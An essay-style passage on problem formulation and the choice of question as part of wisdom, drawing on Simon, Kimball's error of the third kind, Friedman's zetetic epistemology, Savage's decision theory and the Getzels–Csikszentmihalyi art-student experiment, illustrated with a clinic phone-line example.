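# Problem formulation and the choice of question as a part of wisdom

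## Answering a given question and deciding what to ask

Problem formulation means deciding what the problem is and stating it in a form that someone can work on. A doctor does it when deciding whether to treat a tired patient's sleep or test her thyroid, and a town council does it when it decides that a row of empty shops is a problem of rents rather than parking. Researchers in psychology, management, statistics and artificial intelligence have studied problem formulation largely separately and under different names. Most tests of good judgment leave it out, because the tester supplies the question and scores the answer that a person or an AI system gives.

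Psychologists who study creativity speak of problem finding, by which they mean discovering or posing a problem instead of solving one already given. Policy analysts speak of problem structuring, which for Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, covers systematic procedures for structuring ill-defined problems as well as solving them. Even within psychology the vocabulary is a mess. Abdulla and Cramond (2019), in *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy*, went through the English-language literature from 1960 to 2015 and found at least 13 terms for finding a problem in 199 articles, with few attempts to tell the terms apart. They sort the terms into five processes, according to how well defined the problem is and how far the person has to produce ideas or evaluate them. "Problem formulation" is one of their five, a narrower use than the one above. Nor does the work stop once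 someone has stated a problem. The solver may go back and restate it after learning more, as Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) note in *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*

Any statement of a problem frames the situation by fixing which facts, goals and options count. People with different training frame the same situation differently. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, an article on management consulting, describes an industrial engineer who looks at a troubled company and sees workers badly matched to their machines, or materials moving inefficiently through the plant, while another specialist blames the structure of the organisation. Each will then look for evidence of a different problem, and may well find it.

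### Ill-structured problems

A problem is ill structured when nobody has fixed its goal, its options or its test of success in advance. The classic treatment is *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973). Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, objected that people defined such problems only by what they lacked, so he began with the features of a well-structured problem. There has to be a definite criterion for testing a proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it. The solver must be able to represent the starting state, the goal, every state in between, the moves between states, and any knowledge it gains along the way. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation has to match the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation and search.

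Designing a house meets almost none of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem. The architect starts with no definite test for the finished design. No one could list in advance all the structures and materials he might consider (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides), and drawings and models predict the real building only roughly, so roofs leak and doors stick. On Simon's account, architects manage by working on one piece at a time. Thinking about the house brings the heating system to mind, thinking about the heating brings to mind the coldest weather to expect, and by then the architect has a small, well-structured problem that he can solve. Chess is similar. A player considering a single move has a fairly definite problem, but over a whole game she keeps redefining the problem.

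Simon concluded that the problems the world presents are best regarded as ill structured, and that they become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. He granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into this preparation and only a fraction into solving the prepared problem. But he did not accept that problem solving is only preparation. He and his collaborator Allen Newell had argued that, if it were, a person given a string of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, since the rest would need no new preparation. He also saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems require an unknown kind of process, in people or in machines.

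Simon supports his case with worked examples and a sketch of a program, but no experiment. He acknowledged that in the process he described, the architect may never think of a relevant requirement, and then nobody tests the design against it.

### Calibration and deliberation

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen. Forecasting records are usually summarized with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

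If ten of twenty events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A better-informed forecaster might say 90% for ten of the events, nine of which happen, and 10% for the other ten, one of which happens. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.09. If she had rounded her forecasts to 100% and 0%, she would have scored 2/20 = 0.10, slightly worse, because of the two events she got wrong.

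Under this rule a forecaster does best by being honest. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the score to expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

She controls only f, and her best choice is to set it equal to p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty of the event itself, and it depends entirely on which question she is answering.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmarks of metacognition, the monitoring and management of one's own thinking, have also focused on the calibration of confidence judgments. They see an advantage in this because calibration is much more tractable than the broader skills they care about. Researchers have well-developed methods for studying it that work even with nonhuman animals, lend themselves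 to computational modelling, and separate how well a subject does a task from how well it judges its own performance. But the tasks are specific to one domain and often confined to the laboratory, and they miss much of the richness of the intractable everyday problems that, in these researchers' view, people need wisdom for.

A deliberation score is a rating of how well someone weighs reasons and viewpoints on an issue the tester has set. Psychologists' tests of wise reasoning, as Johnson and colleagues describe them, come close to this. Participants get a social dilemma, or a choice between options that seem to have no common measure, and reflect on what should happen next. Human raters, who may be experts, score the reflections on criteria the researchers chose beforehand. Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI systems new and more detailed scenarios of this kind, including some that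 an AI agent might itself face, such as whether to carry out a debatably ethical request. Such a test would measure a good deal of reasoning that calibration misses, but the tester would still supply the dilemma.

### A question about phone lines

Suppose the manager of a clinic keeps hearing that patients wait too long on the phone. The clinic has three lines and takes 40 calls an hour, averaging four minutes each. She asks an adviser how many lines she would need to cut the waiting time. He uses the standard queueing formula, Erlang C, which assumes, among other things, that calls come in at random and that nobody hangs up. It gives an average wait of about nine and a half minutes with three lines, just over a minute with four, and about 17 seconds with five. He recommends five lines and says he is 90% confident that the average wait next month will then be under half a minute.

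Suppose too that over years of such work, nine in ten of his 90% forecasts have come true. He is then perfectly calibrated at that level, and his Brier score on those forecasts is 0.09.

But six in ten of the callers only want to know whether their test results have arrived. If the clinic texted patients when their results came in, and those patients stopped ringing, it would get 16 calls an hour. By the same formula, the average wait on its existing three lines would then be about 13 seconds. That is shorter than the wait with five lines, the clinic would have two fewer lines to pay for and staff, and most of the patients would not need to phone. Even if a third of the patients who were texted still rang, the wait on three lines would be around 47 seconds.

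The mistake was in the manager's question. If the problem is how many lines to have, the relevant facts are how many people call and how long they talk, and the options are three, four, five and so on. This leaves out what the callers want. In Simon's terms, the adviser received a well-structured problem, with a clear test and a short list of candidate solutions, but the manager had structured it badly.

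None of this affects his Brier score, because he forecast the wait with five lines, the clinic installed five lines, and the wait matched his forecast. He might do just as well on a deliberation score. Suppose he writes out his reasoning for a panel of raters. He weighs the cost of staffing against the patients' time, reports what the receptionists think, considers that shorter waits might attract more calls, and admits that he knows little about the winter peak. That is good work on criteria for weighing reasons and viewpoints. A sharp rater might mark him down for never finding out why people were calling, and Johnson and colleagues do count seeking out other perspectives among the strategies of wise people. So a deliberation score could catch the mistake, but only if the rater had already looked beyond the manager's question, which she has not been instructed to do.

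When forecasters choose their own questions, accuracy scores can reward them for choosing easy ones. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties, such as a 99% chance that the clinic will open on Monday, can expect a Brier score of about 0.01, where lower is better. Someone who forecasts a toss-up that matters more to the clinic's plans, such as whether its funding will be renewed, can expect 0.25 even if she knows the odds exactly. A tournament organiser can remove the advantage of easy questions by giving every forecaster the same ones. That is a sensible fix, but it stops the test from measuring how well forecasters choose questions, and it doesn't make the questions worth asking. Someone who is very good at predicting how many blue cars will pass the clinic each day would earn an excellent score for forecasts nobody needs. To credit the choice of question, a scorer would need some measure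 of the value of information, meaning how much an answer can be expected to improve a decision.

### The error of the third kind

Statisticians have had a name for the adviser's mistake since the 1950s. The theory of hypothesis testing recognises two kinds of error, rejecting a hypothesis that is true and failing to reject one that is false. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". (Other statisticians have attached the label "type III error" to different mistakes, such as correctly rejecting a hypothesis for the wrong reason, so it pays to check which one a writer means.)

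Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and took most of his cases from his own experience as a consultant. In one, an engineer studying corrosion brought a busy statistician a list of nineteen particle sizes. His method could not detect anything smaller than 0.7, and he asked how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a sample cut off at that point. The statistician gave him a paper on truncated normal distributions, which answered the question. But the nineteen numbers were not a sample. The engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid and, at various times, worked out what percentage of them were larger than a certain diameter. The measurement times determined the diameters, and the percentages were the real data. He needed probit analysis, and the cut-off hardly mattered.

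In another case a researcher phoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal. The friend told him about a textbook method that assumes the correlations are independent. But the researcher had measured three related variables on the same subjects, and both correlations involved the third, so they were not independent and the method did not apply.

Kimball would not have excused the clinic's adviser just because he answered what the manager asked. He traced these errors to poor communication and blamed both clients who hold back the full story and statisticians who do not ask for it. But he thought statisticians had a duty to guard against this error more carefully than perhaps any other, and he compared one who commits it to a doctor who gives a patient arsenic instead of aspirin.

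The errors in both cases came to light by luck. The engineer noticed that one of his calculated figures fell far outside the range of a table he needed. The researcher ran into his friend at a seminar and thanked him for the advice. Kimball pointed out that people hear only about the errors of this kind that somebody corrects, and inferred that there must be many more. That seems right, but it also means we can't tell from his cases how common the error is.

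David Hand, another statistician, argued more broadly in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994) that much statistical analysis and design is misdirected because statisticians pursue mathematically tractable questions when they should be working out what researchers need to ask. Researchers who benchmark metacognition may similarly focus on calibration because it is the part they know how to measure.

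According to the magazine *Significance*, the statistician George Box distinguished between the "big approximation" made in going from the problem one wants to solve to the problem one can state, and the "small approximation" made in solving the stated problem. John Tukey, in a much-repeated remark, preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. Hand, who complains about misdirected questions himself, has written that he was never entirely convinced by either saying and that they sound like soundbites. His doubt seems fair, because a good answer to a slightly wrong question is still worth having. The five phone lines would have cut the wait from nine and a half minutes to 17 seconds, and a manager might reasonably prefer that to a vague remark that she should think harder about what patients need.

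Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, tried to make the idea precise by treating the error as the probability of solving one problem when the situation called for solving another. They proposed calculating it by looking at how the value of a problem state changes across a set of basic ways of representing the problem. Mitroff and Bonoma applied the notion to research, as the probability of conducting the "wrong" experiment. For the clinic, the two descriptions, too few lines and too many needless calls, would be easy to compare once somebody had proposed both, but the adviser had only the manager's.

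## Does choosing the question belong to wisdom

In her 1990 chapter *Wisdom: the art of problem finding*, the psychologist Patricia Arlin made the most direct argument that choosing the question belongs to wisdom. She accepted that an answer can be wise, but considered it one part of a whole that also includes the formulation of the problem and the questions behind it. She saw wisdom more in those questions than in the solutions that follow from them.

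Arlin built on Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, who wrote in 1945 that thinking serves to discover deeper questions as well as to solve the problem at hand. He added that often "in great discovery the most important thing is that a certain question is found". Arlin proposed that the same may hold for wisdom. She also cited Piaget's remark that new problems often matter more than accepted solutions.

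This is weak support for a claim about wisdom. Wertheimer and Piaget were writing about discovery and research, and a physicist who finds a great question may still run his life badly. An example from ordinary life supports the claim better. Suppose a man asks two friends whether to take a job in another city. One compares the salaries, rents and schools and gives him careful advice. The other has noticed that he has applied for five jobs in five distant cities, and asks what he is trying to get away from. Most people would call the second friend wiser, although she has not answered his question.

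The example supports the modest claim that asking well is part of wisdom, but not Arlin's stronger view that wisdom lies more in questions than in solutions. The man still has to decide what to do, and someone who always found the real question but always answered it badly would be a poor adviser. There are serious objections even to the modest claim.

### What a current model of wisdom covers

Johnson and colleagues argue that nobody would need wisdom if life were like a textbook, where every problem has a correct answer and the information needed to find it is provided. (A textbook also supplies the questions.) They call many real problems intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimisation do not work on them. Two goals may have no common scale, a choice may change what the chooser wants, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the calculation may need more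 resources than anyone has.

They illustrate this with three examples. Willa's children are fighting over money, and she persuades them to compromise for the sake of their relationship as siblings. Daphne, a leading cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history than she does. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused the loss.

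On their account, wise people use two levels of strategy. Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions and include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal procedures such as the risk scores Daphne uses. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking the inputs they need, resolving conflicts between them, and monitoring outcomes for nonsense. These processes draw on skills such as intellectual humility, seeking other people's perspectives, and context adaptability, which means identifying the features that make a situation like or unlike others.

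The clinic's adviser could satisfy all three processes in this model and still answer the wrong question. He sought the inputs that his formula needed. His forecast was plausible, and in fact correct, so checking the outcome would not have helped. He had only one strategy, so he had no conflict to resolve.

The supporting skills would have helped more. With more context adaptability, he might have remembered another office where most calls turned out to be of one kind. With more perspective seeking, he would have talked to the receptionists, who know what callers want. Daphne's case shows how this could work, because she recognises that her own strategies do not fit the patient, and her colleague can supply facts that change how the case looks.

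Still, the model mostly starts after somebody has described the situation. Johnson and colleagues write that object-level strategies define the search space and that metacognition helps people navigate it. Formulating a problem means defining that space, and they say much less about how to do it well. In their example, Willa's children pose a problem about dividing money, and she replaces it with a problem about how they will get on in twenty years. They attribute this to life experience and perhaps a rule of thumb, "prioritize family relationships", but one could as easily say that she changed the question.

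They do describe one aim of wise metacognition as clarity about a situation, which people reach by evaluating and coordinating competing interpretations. That is very close to choosing between framings. The model seems to lack a step for noticing that all the available interpretations are poor, or for producing a new one. Such a step would be easy to add and consistent with the rest of the model.

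### Believing well and inquiring well

Much of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, deals with norms of belief, such as the rule that a person may believe what her evidence strongly supports. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman (2020) argued that familiar norms of belief conflict with the norms of inquiry, which she called "zetetic", from a Greek verb for seeking.

Her main example is a person in the window business who needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, and who stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour counting them. To get the count right, this person has to ignore the crowd and everything she could work out from what she already knows.

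Friedman starts from the norm that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to doing so. Counting windows for an hour takes sustained attention, so someone doing it ought not to spend that hour forming beliefs about passers-by. But the standard norm permits her to believe anything for which she has excellent evidence, including facts about the passers-by. If both are norms of the same kind, as Friedman thinks, epistemic norms both permit and forbid the same belief. Some philosophers hold the stricter view that people *ought* to believe whatever their evidence supports, which would give her two duties she cannot both fulfil.

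Friedman suggests that the norms of belief may have to change. In *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Haziza (2023) takes her to mean that the only genuine epistemic norms are norms of inquiry.

Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, accepts that there is a tension but denies that it requires revising the norms of belief. He compares it to the difference between judging an intention and judging the procedure that produced it. A lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers in a riptide and at once sets out to save the nearest. She ought to have intended to save another swimmer first, because that swimmer was in greater danger and she could have seen it. But she was right to decide quickly, because a longer look would have taken too much time. Both judgments are true because the first is about her intention and the second is about how she decided. In the same way, a belief can fit the evidence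 even though the person ought to have been looking into something else.

Friedman and Thorstad disagree about what the traditional norms apply to. Friedman states them as rules for the act of forming a belief, which takes attention and therefore competes with counting. Thorstad replies that leading defenders of those norms meant to assess the beliefs a person holds at a moment, and explicitly denied that they were telling anyone how to inquire over time. He seems right about what they meant, but it remains an open question whether a theory of rational thinking should also cover inquiry over time.

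Falbo (2023) gives a different reply in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*. She thinks norms of inquiry are ordinary practical norms that happen to serve the goal of knowing something. A cook who wants to make a gourmet dinner has reason to go shopping, but we don't need special gastronomic norms to explain why. Similarly, people inquire better when they aren't hungry, but it would be odd to count eating a sandwich as something epistemic norms require. Falbo adds that an irrational belief can sometimes help an inquiry while a rational one is useless to it, so usefulness for inquiry can't be what makes a belief rational.

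For Thorstad, the clinic adviser's belief about the waiting time was good, but his inquiry may still have been bad. Falbo would presumably call the bad inquiry a practical failing, which fits rather well with the old idea of wisdom as good practical judgment. Friedman would want to count it as an epistemic failing too. On all three accounts, someone whose beliefs are consistently excellent can still inquire poorly.

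Friedman's principle does not rule out the adviser's mistake either. It applies to someone who already wants to answer a particular question, and the adviser did want to know how many lines would cut the wait. Friedman says that a full set of norms would also cover when to start, switch or give up an inquiry, but she leaves those norms aside.

Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology*, imagines wondering on a waterfront walk why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.", and then dropping the question. A week later she wins a boat and has to name it, so she looks up the letters. They stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship, so they don't suit her boat, which is a canoe. Before she looked them up, she had no more evidence about the letters than she'd had the week before, but the question had become worth answering because she now had a decision that depended on it.

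### Could a calibrated agent work out what to ask?

The boat example suggests that choosing questions may not require a separate skill. An agent with trustworthy probabilities could list the questions it might ask, estimate the value of the information each would yield, and pick the one with the highest value. Choosing a question would then require only calibration and arithmetic, and a separate test of it would be redundant.

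The objection relies too heavily on calibration. A forecaster who says 50% every time can be perfectly calibrated, as the earlier example showed, yet she would rank questions quite differently from someone better informed. The ranking also depends on what the agent wants. The objection is much stronger if the agent also has well-informed probabilities and a complete account of its goals, but the list of questions to be ranked is still a problem.

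The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave this kind of decision theory its standard axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), explained it with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The possible states of the world are that the egg is good or that it is rotten. The possible acts are to break it into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. Each act has a consequence in each state, for instance six eggs' worth of omelette and a saucer to wash. The cook should choose the act *f* with the highest expected utility,

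Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P(s) is the probability of each state, and u measures how much the cook likes the consequence.

This formula ranks the acts someone has listed by their results in the states someone has listed, so a cook could apply it correctly without wondering whether the guest eats eggs.

Savage saw the limitation of his own theory, in which a person considers every act and outcome in advance. His son recalls in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that he contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap", which stands for the theory, with the proverb that you can cross that bridge when you come to it. Binmore uses both proverbs in *Making decisions in large worlds* to define two kinds of situation. In a small world people can always look before they leap, while in a large world there are some bridges they cannot cross until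 they reach them. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess by looking before every leap. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Binmore notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians proceed as if it were always the rational way to choose.

People therefore have to select a small world from the large one before they can use the theory. Savage said he could not give criteria for doing this and suspected that it was a matter of judgment and experience, with no complete set of rules. He added that people do it often and largely agree in practice. The theory's founder thus left to judgment a step that the reduction would have to derive from the theory.

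In the clinic manager's small world, the only options are more phone lines or fewer, and the clinic already has the figures that decide between them. Finding out why people ring has no value in that world, because no answer would change the best number of lines. Once someone adds the option of texting patients their results, why people ring becomes the most valuable question on the list. An agent could compute the value of every question without error and still misjudge this one, because the computation depends on which options are already included.

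A defender of the reduction might say that a calibrated agent can allow for its own blind spots. Suppose the adviser looks back and finds that in one job out of five, somebody later came up with an explanation that nobody had considered. He can put 20% on "something we have not thought of" and be calibrated. This is sensible, and it may well convince him to spend a morning looking around. But the estimate gives him no reason to spend that morning with the receptionists rather than the telephone company. He also can't update in the usual way on what he sees there, because he would need to know how likely each observation is if the unnamed explanation is true.

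Economists and logicians who study unawareness, the condition of not having a possibility in mind at all, have found it hard to fit into the usual framework. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini titled a 1998 paper *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule, reverse Bayesianism, for revising beliefs once a new possibility has come to mind. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink but keep their ratios. If an adviser was 60% sure that the clinic had too few lines and 40% sure that its staff talked too long, and then gives half of his belief to a newly noticed third cause, the first two fall to 30% and 20%. The rule applies only after the third cause has occurred to him, so it does not help him think of it. It also does not determine how much belief the new cause should get.

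The objection does hold when the candidate questions are already known and the goals are clear. Choosing among them is then largely a matter of calculating from probabilities and stakes, which an AI system might do better than any person. Coming up with the candidate questions is a further ability that calibration doesn't provide.

### Perhaps it is creativity

If thinking of a question nobody has asked is the part that is hard to reduce to calculation, it may belong with creativity. Johnson and colleagues point out that people readily call it wise to apply life experience or admit ignorance, but not to crack a clever joke or write a beautiful sonnet. Coming up with an unusual question seems similar to writing a sonnet. Most psychologists who measure problem finding are creativity researchers, and they report that it is associated with creativity. Even the writers Arlin relies on were writing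 about discovery.

The objection is at least half right. A person can come up with dozens of original questions without knowing which of them matter, and nobody would call him wise for that. A friend who responds to every problem with an interesting new way of looking at it can also be exhausting.

But finding a problem involves evaluation as well as invention, and Abdulla and Cramond sorted its processes partly on that basis. The friend who asked the job-seeker what he was getting away from needed little invention to think of her question, but she had to see that it mattered more than the rents and that he could stand to hear it.

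Wise people can also get original ideas from others. Daphne asks a colleague about what she doesn't know, and a manager with no original ideas can ask the receptionists what they would change and recognise a good suggestion when she hears it. It seems fair to call her wise and the receptionist who thought of it inventive. So a test that only counts how many original problems people find measures something other than wisdom.

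Johnson and colleagues' account of what wisdom is for supports the same conclusion. If wisdom is for situations where goals conflict and nobody can list the possible outcomes, deciding what to work on in such a situation is a clear case of it. Writing a sonnet can be difficult, but it is usually not an attempt to manage such a situation.

### Whose values make a question good?

Suppose some of the clinic's callers are elderly people who live alone, and the receptionists think the chat does them good. The manager who wants to save money will ask how to reduce the calls. A doctor worried about isolation may ask which patients ring most often and whether anyone visits them. Both questions are sensible, and the choice between them depends on what one cares about, so scoring people on whether they choose the right question would seem to reward them for sharing the scorer's values.

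This worry is real, and it is worst in public policy. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. They concluded that policies responding to social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions without severe qualifications. They called such problems wicked, meaning resistant to solution. Von Hippel and von Krogh (2016), in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, a paper on problem solving in organisations, give the example of a national forest where some visitors come for motor sports and others for quiet. If each group would accept only solutions that ruin the place for the other, they may be unable to agree on any statement of the problem.

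A scorer can deal with part of this by first writing down the goals of the clinic, or of the person asking for advice. She can then judge how well a question serves those goals without endorsing them. Many comparisons between questions will also give the same result under quite different goals. Finding out why patients ring is more useful than predicting how many blue cars will pass the door, whether the goal is to save money, shorten waits or help lonely patients.

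The usual tests also depend on value judgements. A tournament organiser who gives every question the same weight has decided that a question about blue cars counts for as much as one about a clinic's funding. A panel that rates reasoning has decided which considerations deserve credit. These choices are easier to overlook because the organiser makes them before anybody takes the test.

Johnson and colleagues suggest another way around the problem in their discussion of AI. Because people disagree about values, and today's values may turn out to be mistaken, they would give AI systems the right strategies instead of the "right" values. For question choice, this might mean checking whether someone consulted the people affected and considered more than one description of the situation. That would help, but it would not remove values from the choice. One strategy they suggest is a bias toward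 inaction, where a system does not act if any one of several conflicting norms implies a risk of harm. People who think the existing state of affairs is the main harm will not see that strategy as neutral.

They also treat specifying a goal as a typical intractable problem, because many of the assumptions behind a goal go unspoken and people rely on common sense to fill them in. The manager asked about phone lines and left the adviser to guess that she wanted patients to wait less. An AI system given the same request would have to make the same guess.

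Choosing questions depends on values, as does the rest of wisdom. Most models of wisdom, as Johnson and colleagues describe them, treat concern for others and the common good as central. In Balance Theory, for instance, wise people weigh their own interests against those of others and of society. Someone who asks penetrating questions about how to cheat pensioners out of their savings is skilled at formulating problems, but few people would call him wise. So skill in choosing questions can be part of wisdom, but it is not enough without decent goals.

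### When the solution comes first

Many designers and planners doubt that formulating a problem is a separate step from solving it. Rittel and Webber held that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information a person needs to understand it depends on the solutions she has in mind. In their view, finding the source of the problem also means finding where to intervene. Someone who thinks poverty comes from a lack of skills will see the schools as part of the problem and need to know about them, while someone who thinks it comes from the regional economy will need to know about employers.

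The philosopher Donald Schön made a related observation about skilled professionals in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). In one of his cases, an architecture student is stuck because she cannot fit the shape of a school building to the slope of its site. Her teacher tells her to impose a simple geometry on the slope anyway, sketches it, and looks at the result. The sketch produces some useful spaces that neither of them had planned, and these change what they are trying to achieve. The teacher frames the problem by trying out a solution, much as Simon's architect discovers requirements when the design brings them to mind.

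Von Hippel and von Krogh go further and argue that people often solve problems without formulating them at all. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked at a luggage company, was hauling two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker rolling a machine on a wheeled skid. He told his wife that this was what luggage needed, and later fixed casters and a strap to a suitcase. On their reading, he recognised the need and the solution together, without first defining a problem. They describe a somewhat purer case in which an employee wanders through a trade show, sees new payroll software, and only then realises that the old system was deficient.

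They describe two landscapes, one of needs and one of solutions. Solving a problem means linking a point on one to a point on the other, and the pair is viable if the benefit of meeting the need at least equals the cost of the solution. They also question the boundary between needs and solutions. If the need is "I need special lumber", travelling to Helsinki to buy it seems part of the solution, but a person can also start from "I need to arrange a lumber-buying trip to Helsinki". Skipping the formulation avoids its cost, which can be considerable, and the limits that any formulation puts on the possible solutions.

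They have some evidence that early formulations go wrong. In one study, two new factory machines built to fixed specifications failed repeatedly in use, most often because the original problem statement lacked information about the real operating environment. They acknowledge that they have only illustrative examples for their larger claim, that discovering need and solution together is common and sometimes better than formulating the problem first. Inventors' stories of sudden insight also tend to leave out the times when someone saw a similar object and invented nothing.

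All this counts against the idea that people first state a problem and then solve it, and a person who settles on the question early will often settle on the wrong one. It counts much less against formulation as an ability, because two things can develop together and one can still be good when the other is bad. The clinic's manager might have walked past a stall selling a text-message service and seen at once that it would suit her clinic. She would then have skipped the formulation that misled the adviser. But to recognise the service as useful, she would have had to know, or find out, that most of her callers only wanted their results. If most of them had been ringing to describe new symptoms, the service would have been a waste of money.

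Sadow made a judgment of this kind too. Many travellers must have seen heavy things on wheels, but he recognised that this was relevant to suitcases. A test that asked him to write down his problem before looking for solutions would have missed that judgment, because at that point he knew only that his two bags were heavy and he was queuing at customs.

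## Problem finding in people: how it was measured and taught

In the 1960s Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, psychologists at the University of Chicago, studied problem finding by watching art students draw, without asking them to state a problem. A student drawing a still life has to decide what the picture will be about as well as how to draw it, and if the objects are on a table, an observer can see much of this deciding. Researchers who study problem finding usually trace their subject back to this work. *The Creative Vision* (1976), by Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi, describes it in full.

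Getzels placed problems on a range from presented to discovered. A sum in a schoolbook is a presented problem, because somebody already knows the question, the method and the answer, and the pupil only has to follow the steps. In a discovered problem, nobody has yet formulated the question, a method or a test for the answer. Most art is much closer to the discovered end.

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984), in *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, a Spanish translation of a chapter from the book, also explain where discovered problems come from. They think an artist starts with a vague tension and has to turn it into a problem before he can work on it. One student had mixed feelings about women and was preoccupied with a young woman whose calm manner seemed to hide something tragic. They interpret his choice and arrangement of the sexually suggestive objects as an expression of this conflict,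 though one could probably tell a similar story about almost any drawing.

Csikszentmihalyi later used the distinction against Herbert Simon, who claimed that his computer program, given the right information, could repeat famous discoveries in physics and chemistry within minutes. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one, because the original scientists had to work out which information mattered. That is a fair point about the program, but it doesn't refute Simon's broader view that preparing a problem takes the same kinds of mental steps as solving one.

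### Thirty-one art students and a table of objects

*The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the 1971 paper in which Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels reported the drawing experiment. The participants were 31 men in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift, an antique book and a velvet hat. He moved any objects he liked to a second table, arranged them, and drew with no time limit until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer sat in the room, taking notes and photographs. Afterwards, 23 of the 31 students said that working this way differed very little from how they usually worked.

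Before a student began to draw, the observer recorded how many objects he touched and what he did with them. A student scored 1 for exploration if he only carried objects across, 2 if he held one up to his eyes or felt its weight, 3 if he experimented, for instance by looking through the prism or folding the hat, and 5 if he did both of the things that scored 2 and 3. The psychologists also scored how unusual his choices were. The book, which most students chose, scored 1, and the lens, which almost nobody chose, scored 25.5.

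They took three further measures once the drawing was under way. They used the photographs to work out what share of the session had passed before the picture's final structure appeared. They noted whether the student switched paper or medium or rearranged the objects. They also scored how far the drawing departed from the objects on the table, from plain copying to moving them and adding others that weren't there.

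Five well-known artists and critics then rated every drawing from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made it. The table gives the correlations between the students' behaviour and two of these ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other.

| What the psychologists scored | Originality | Craftsmanship |
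|---|---|---|
| Number of objects handled | .52 | .16 |
| Unusualness of objects chosen | .42 | .22 |
| Exploration of objects | .58 | .34 |
| *Combined score before drawing* | .54 | .28 |
| Time until final structure appeared | .08 | −.18 |
| Changes of paper, medium or arrangement | .37 | .01 |
| Departures from the objects on the table | .61 | .37 |
| *Combined score while drawing* | .38 | .12 |

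Students who explored more before drawing produced work that the judges found more original, though not reliably better made. With only 31 students, a correlation of .54 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .23 to .75, so the experiment gives decent evidence that there is some relation but very little about how strong it is. It also can't show that what students did before drawing mattered more than what they did while drawing, because a gap like the one between .54 and .38 could easily arise by chance in a group this small.

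The judges did not agree closely. Any two judges' ratings of originality would typically have correlated at only about .31, although the sum of all five ratings was steadier, with a reliability of .69. Disagreement of this kind usually makes a relation harder to detect rather than creating a false one. A bigger concern is that some of the measures come close to scoring the same thing twice. If a student draws a lens that hardly anyone else has drawn, his picture will look original to a judge who sees all 31 pictures. This is less of a concern for the number of objects a student handled, because most of those objects were never drawn.

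Later accounts tend to stress how long the students put off settling on a design. In his introduction to the 2014 volume, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their beginnings to ones whose structure was clear from the first strokes. *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, by his former student Keith Sawyer, similarly describes half of the students settling quickly while the others explored for up to 50 minutes of an hour-long session (the original paper contradicts the one-hour limit). Contrary to these accounts, how long the final structure took to appear had almost no relation to originality or overall value in the 1971 figures. Csikszentmihalyi may have had a different measure in mind, since he used about a dozen. In the published figures, the students who did better explored more and changed more.

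Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality. They saw the handling as a visible sign of something artists normally do in their heads. A more talented student might both explore more and draw more originally, without either causing the other. They also doubted that the result would hold everywhere, because for much of history people saw originality as an obstacle to great work.

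### What became of the students

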